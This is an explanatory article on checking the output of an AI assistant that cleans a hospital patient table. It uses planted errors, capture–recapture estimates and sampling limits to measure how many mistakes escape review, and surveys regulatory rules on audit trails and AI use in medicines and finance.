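A hospital's researchers want to know why some patients return soon after going home. Their table has 50,000 rows, one per patient except for 300 exact duplicates. They ask an AI assistant to remove the duplicates, write the dates as year-month-day, and add a column showing who returned within 30 days. To test the researchers' checks, a colleague then plants eight changes in the assistant's output file, each of a kind that software makes silently.

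| Planted change | Rows affected | Counts and totals | Value rules | Full diff | 100 random rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient number 004172 becomes 4172 | 4,500 | Miss | Find | Find | Over 99% |
| Ward code DEC1 becomes 1 December | 350 | Miss | Find | Find | 50% |
| Twins with the same surname and birth date become one patient | 1 | Find | Miss | Find | 0.2% |
| The rare drug chlorpropamide becomes the commoner chlorpromazine | 6 | Miss | Miss | Find | 1% |
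| Patients without a discharge date disappear | 180 | Find | Miss | Find | 30% |
| A blood sugar of 5.5 becomes 99 after a change of unit | 2,000 | Find | Find | Find | 98% |
| A blank smoking status becomes "non-smoker" | 900 | Find | Miss | Find | 84% |
| The 30 days run from admission instead of discharge | 250 | Miss | Miss | Miss | 0% |

All the numbers are illustrative. The last column gives the chance that a random sample of rows from the original includes at least one affected row. The reader would still have to notice the change in the returned file.

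Counts, totals and value rules take a few minutes to run and together catch six of the eight changes. They miss the wrong drug, because chlorpromazine is a permitted value and six altered entries hardly affect any total, but the full diff catches it. No check in the table catches the wrong starting point for the 30 days, because the original has no such column to compare. To find that error, someone who knows the study has to read the definition.

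One change can also hide another. If the diff matches rows by patient number, the 4,500 shortened numbers look like 4,500 missing patients and 4,500 new ones. The 181 patients who really are missing are then hard to find in a list of 4,681. The diff also can't compare the other columns for any patient it fails to match, so the researchers have to restore the zeros and run it again.

The list then shrinks to 181 patients, and 180 of them have no discharge date. The other is the missing twin, who is easy to overlook if one assumes that the same explanation covers all 181. Each cause should account for an exact number of rows, and those numbers should add up to the total.

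### How much escapes two layers

Because two checks often miss the same errors, the escape rate after checks A and B is

share of errors A misses × share of those errors that B also misses.

Suppose a file contains 200 errors, A misses 40% of them and B misses 30%. The result depends on which errors B misses:

| How the misses overlap | Share of A's misses that B also misses | Escape rate | Errors left |
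|---|---|---|---|
| No error gets past both | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| The misses are independent | 30% | 12% | 24 |
| B does worse on the errors A missed | 60% | 24% | 48 |
| A also missed every error that B missed | 75% | 30% | 60 |

A user who assumes the checks are independent expects 24 errors to remain, but the true number could be more than twice that. In the last row, A catches no errors that B misses.

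To find out which row applies, the user can test B on only the errors that A missed. B's overall detection rate is less useful because it includes errors that A would have found.

In the patient table, value rules miss five of the eight changes. A colleague who skims the returned file for odd entries might notice the date among the ward codes and the blood sugar of 99, but the rules already catch both. Counts and totals catch three of the five changes that the rules miss. The next check added should therefore work differently from those already in use, even if its detection rate is lower.

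### Measuring a detection rate with planted errors

A team can measure its detection rate. One person plants errors in random rows of a copy of the returned file and keeps a list of them. The others run their usual checks on the copy without seeing the list. If they find 30 of 40 planted errors, their detection rate is 75%. With only 40 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 60% to 86%.

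The result can also be used to estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose the team found 15 real errors during the same test. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, those 15 are about 75% of the total, so the file had about 20 and about five are left. Given the uncertainty in the detection rate, the number left could be from about two to ten.

Planting errors works only if they resemble the real ones. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) report in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* that Briand and colleagues, when testing inspections of software documents, put 15 to 29 real errors back into each document instead of inventing them. People had made these errors while writing the document or had discovered them later. An office can do the same with errors from its own past projects.

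The team should record results by type of error. An overall detection rate of 75% could mean that the team found all 20 shortened patient numbers but only 10 of 20 altered drug names. For checks by eye, the measured rate is probably too high, because planting errors makes them more common than usual. Afterwards the team has to delete the test copy, or someone may analyse it by mistake.

### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

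Two reviewers can estimate how many errors remain without planting any, using a method from ecology called capture–recapture. Ecologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and later count how many animals in a new catch have marks. Software engineers have used the method since 1992 to estimate the number of errors left after an inspection.

Suppose reviewer A finds 20 errors in the patient table and reviewer B finds 15, with 10 errors on both lists. B found half of A's errors, which suggests that B finds about half of all errors. B's 15 errors would then be half of the total, so the total is about 30. Written as a formula,

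estimated total = (A's errors × B's errors) / errors on both lists.

The two reviewers found 25 different errors out of an estimated 30, so about five remain. The overlap also gives each reviewer's detection rate, as Gadrich and Katriel (2017) explain in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*. A found 10 of the 15 errors that B found, or 67%, and B found 50% of the errors that A found. They would therefore both miss 0.33 × 0.50, or about 17%, of the errors, which is five out of 30.

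The overlap has a large effect on the answer. When it is small, a version known as the Chapman estimate is steadier:

estimated total = (A's errors + 1)(B's errors + 1) / (errors on both lists + 1) − 1.

For the same two reviewers, with 20 and 15 errors, it gives:

| Errors on both lists | Different errors found | Estimated total | Estimated number left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 23 | 25 | 2 |
| 10 | 25 | 30 | 5 |
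| 5 | 30 | 55 | 25 |
| 0 | 35 | 335 | 300 |

The last row is not a usable estimate. With no overlap, the simpler formula divides by zero, and the Chapman estimate rests on almost no data. Overlap can be zero when a person and an AI system review the same work. *Context Engineering* (2026) reports a case in which the tool that built the work caught almost none of the false citations and arithmetic errors in it, while the tool that audited the work caught almost all of them. The two had no finds in common, so the simpler formula gave no estimate.

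The method assumes that the reviewers work independently, that all errors are equally easy to find, and that every find is a real error. Each assumption can fail in a way that pushes the estimate up or down:

| What goes wrong | Effect on the overlap | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Some errors are easy for both reviewers and others are hard for both | Too large | Too low |
| The reviewers discuss their finds before finishing | Too large | Too low |
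| Each reviewer looks for different kinds of error | Too small | Too high |
| Some finds are false alarms | Too small for the length of the lists | Too high |

Takamatsu and colleagues give an example of the third problem from a study of citations in mathematics textbooks. One program searched for citations by label and another for those by name. The name search found only 21.4% of the citations by label, partly because authors tend to cite a result by label or by name, but not both, so the estimated total was probably too high.

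False alarms make the estimated total too high, as they do in wildlife studies that identify animals by their DNA. An error in reading a sample creates a "ghost" animal that nobody can catch again, so the population looks larger than it is. Takamatsu and colleagues checked the size of this effect against a complete index of links between parts of a mathematical proof. When 81.8% of a text search's matches were real, the estimate was 1.22 times the true number of links, which is 1/0.818.

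If five of A's 20 finds in the patient table are actually correct values, the estimated total drops from 30 to 22.5, and the number left drops from five to two or three. The reviewers should therefore check every find against the source before they compare lists. They also need to record the row and column of each find, since the two counts alone don't show the overlap.

For data files, the most dangerous problem is the first one in the table, because it makes a file look cleaner than it is. If neither reviewer thinks to ask where the 30 days start, that error appears on neither list and doesn't raise the estimate. Two reviewers are also fewer than the four inspectors that *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives as the minimum for suitable estimates. With more reviewers, statisticians can use models that allow for differences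 in how hard the errors are to find, how good the reviewers are, or both (*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting*, 2018).

When two reviewers check a file, a small overlap between the errors they find is a good reason to keep looking, but a large overlap is much weaker evidence that the file is clean.

### What a sample without errors shows

Suppose a user compares 300 random rows with the original and finds nothing wrong. If a share p of all rows is wrong, the chance of a clean sample of n rows is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly

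highest plausible error rate = 3/n.

If a sample of 300 rows has no errors, the statistical rule of three puts the upper limit on the error rate at 1%. If more than 1% of all the rows were wrong, a sample of that size would have no errors less than 5% of the time.

| Rows compared, no errors found | Highest plausible error rate | Wrong rows in a table of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,500 |
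| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |

The rule assumes that the reader notices every wrong row. A reader who notices only 60% of them has to divide the limit by 0.6, which turns 3/n into 5/n. A clean sample of 300 rows is then compatible with about 830 wrong rows.

It also applies only when the sample contains no errors. One error raises the limit to about 4.7/n. A user who corrects an error and then treats the sample as clean is misusing the rule, because the error was evidence about the 49,700 rows that nobody read.

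An error rate may be low overall but high in a small group. The six patients with the wrong drug are 0.012% of the table, and a sample of 300 rows has less than a 4% chance of including any of them. But if only 20 patients took chlorpropamide, the change affects 30% of them. For a study of that drug, the user should compare all 20.

A full diff makes sampling unnecessary for columns that should not have changed. Sampling is more useful for new columns. If the researchers check by hand whether each of 300 random patients returned within 30 days, they have a 78% chance of including at least one of the 250 wrong entries. They will recognise the error only if they count the 30 days from discharge.

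### Three levels of checking

Running every check on every file would cost more than most errors do. A rough way to value a check is

chance of a serious error × share of such errors the check finds × cost of the error.

If there is a 5% chance of an error that would cost $20,000, and a check finds 60% of such errors, the check is worth about $600. These inputs are usually guesses, but even guesses can show that two hours of checking is reasonable for one file and wasteful for another. Three levels cover most cases:

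| Level | Example | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory work | A first look at whether long stays go with more returns | Untouched original, row and blank counts, control totals, a reading of the definitions |
| Internal decision | Whether to open a follow-up clinic | The same, plus value rules, a full diff and a separate calculation of the key figure |
| Published or regulated result | A paper, or evidence for a new treatment | The same, plus a saved script and log, a second analysis from the original, a test with planted errors and a named person who approves the result |

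Reading the definitions takes only a few minutes, so it belongs at every level.

How easily people can undo a decision matters as much as the amount at stake. Lighter checks may be enough when a hospital opens a clinic for a three-month trial, because it can close the clinic, but closing a ward and losing its staff is much harder to reverse.

Being able to undo a mistake helps only if someone notices it. Takamatsu and colleagues describe volunteers who were shortening the computer code of a very long mathematical proof. One change deleted eight definitions as unused, although the code still needed at least one of them. The code stopped compiling, and another change restored six of the definitions three minutes after the deletion went in. Light checks were enough for the volunteers because this kind of mistake showed up at once and the old version was still there, whereas no error appears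 when a patient table is missing 180 people.

The level of checking should depend on how people use the result, and that use can change. An exploratory figure often ends up on a slide, and someone then bases a decision on it. Writing "only counts and totals checked" next to the figure lets the next person see what still needs checking.

### Rules for clinical trials and medicines

Medicines regulators already require much of the strictest level. Trials follow the good clinical practice guideline published by the ICH, an international council that coordinates rules on medicines. Under this guideline, computer systems should keep the first entry and every later change or deletion. The automatic log of these changes, called an audit trail, should stay switched on. Trial sponsors should also be able to trace every transformation of the data, and should explain why they excluded any participant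 or data point.

Under these rules, an audit trail would record all the planted changes to existing patient data, provided the assistant worked inside the trial's own system. If someone exported the table, had an assistant clean it and imported the result, the trail might show little more than the import. But the guideline also calls for reconciling data after a transfer, which should reveal the missing patients. It also calls for an analysis plan, in which the researchers would define a return within 30 days.

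Under the guideline's sections on data handling, which don't mention AI, each correction should be attributed to the person or computerised system that made it and supported by source records. If an AI assistant replaced a drug name from memory, the correction would lack that support even if the new name were right.

There is little evidence on how many errors these rules prevent. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has reminded sponsors of the requirements for computer systems because recent inspections raised doubts about the integrity and reliability of trial data. Inspectors find some failures, but that doesn't show how many they miss or how much worse the data would be without the rules.

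Regulators have proposed a much stricter approach to AI in medicine manufacturing. The draft of *Annex 22* from PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates, says that language models should not be used where they directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, partly because the same input may not give the same output. In less critical work, a qualified person is responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

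The draft is less clear about how it would treat an ordinary script that a model wrote and a person tested, since such a script can give the same output every time. The draft also requires an AI model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. A company can't show this unless it has measured how many errors its staff made before, for example by planting errors and counting how many they missed.

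The ban on language models may not last. After a consultation in 2025 showed support for allowing them, EMA invited experts to a workshop in the summer of 2026. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the questions included whether human oversight is sufficient and whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of safeguards would be enough. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027 as the expected publication date for Annex 22 and list an advanced draft of new rules on computer systems in clinical trials as expected by late 2026.

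EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) recommends that companies document processing steps and analytical decisions so that others can trace and verify them. It also recommends testing the complete system, including how people and the AI work together. For the patient table, a company would plant errors and count how many remain after both the assistant and the reviewers have finished.

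The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), to a small drug maker that had used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and production records without checking the results. The company had also sold drugs without first showing that its manufacturing process worked reliably. When inspectors pointed out that the law requires this step, the company replied that the AI agent had never mentioned the requirement.

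The FDA told the company that an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear anything an AI agent produces for this purpose. The case concerns documents rather than data tables, and the error was an omission, which reviewers are particularly bad at noticing. Such a review would have helped only if the reviewer knew the law.

### Controls on financial spreadsheets

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires company officers to assess whether their controls over financial reporting work. Panko and Ordway (2008) apply this requirement to spreadsheets in *Sarbanes-Oxley*. Managers who find even one weakness that could let a material error through may not call their controls effective. The usual threshold for a material error is 5% of revenue, so a filter that silently dropped 4% of sales might not count as one.

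The most specific guidance Panko and Ordway found was a six-page 2004 report by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. It recommends approving and testing each change, tracking versions, locking formulas, reconciling the inputs, and having someone other than the developer inspect the logic. In the patient table, reconciling the inputs would reveal the missing patients and the changed blood sugar values. Inspecting the logic might reveal that the 30 days were counted from the wrong starting point, although Panko and Ordway think one inspector is too few.

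Companies appear to have often neglected these controls. In 2005, Panko polled an online audience of about 800 finance professionals. About 88% said their company used spreadsheets of material importance in financial reporting, but only 16% said it tested nearly all of them. Most of what they called testing was just looking the spreadsheet over. These answers are more than 20 years old and come from people who chose to attend, so they are weak evidence about practice today.

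A control can fail because staff don't carry it out as written, as a fraud at the American bank Allfirst shows. The currency trader John Rusnak hid losses of $691.2 million. The bank calculated a measure of risk for each trader, and back-office staff were supposed to collect the data for it independently. Rusnak persuaded them to use data from his own computer, and he altered that data. The bank discovered the fraud when a supervisor noticed that nobody was confirming his trades with the other parties, although the bank's procedures required it.

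Silent data changes aren't meant to deceive, but a check can miss them in the same way it misses deliberate deception. If a reviewer recounts the returning patients from the cleaned table instead of the original, the count will match and the reviewer won't notice that 180 patients are missing.

### Screening by journals

Scientific journals could easily search authors' data files for known kinds of damage. Abeysooriya and colleagues wrote in 2021 that editors had not yet set up systems to find damaged gene names before publication. Such a system would raise few false alarms, since only about 1% of the files that the researchers' script flagged were undamaged.

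The workload would also be small. The script flagged about 730 files a year, and 741 journals had published at least one Excel gene list, so the average was about one flagged file per journal per year. Even *Nature Communications*, which had the most affected papers, would have returned a damaged file to its authors only about once a week. These figures cover only freely available genomics papers, so the full workload would be larger.

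Asking authors to share more data doesn't prevent the damage. *Nature Communications* recommends that authors supply the data behind their charts, but the percentage of its papers with damaged gene lists rose from 33.3% in 2014 to 39.5% in 2020. Sharing lets other people find the errors, as they did with the scans, but only after publication.

In the patient table, a journal's script could find the ward code that became a date, and perhaps the shortened patient numbers and the blood sugar values. It could not find the missing patients, the merged twins or the wrong drug, because the journal has no original to compare with the cleaned file it receives.
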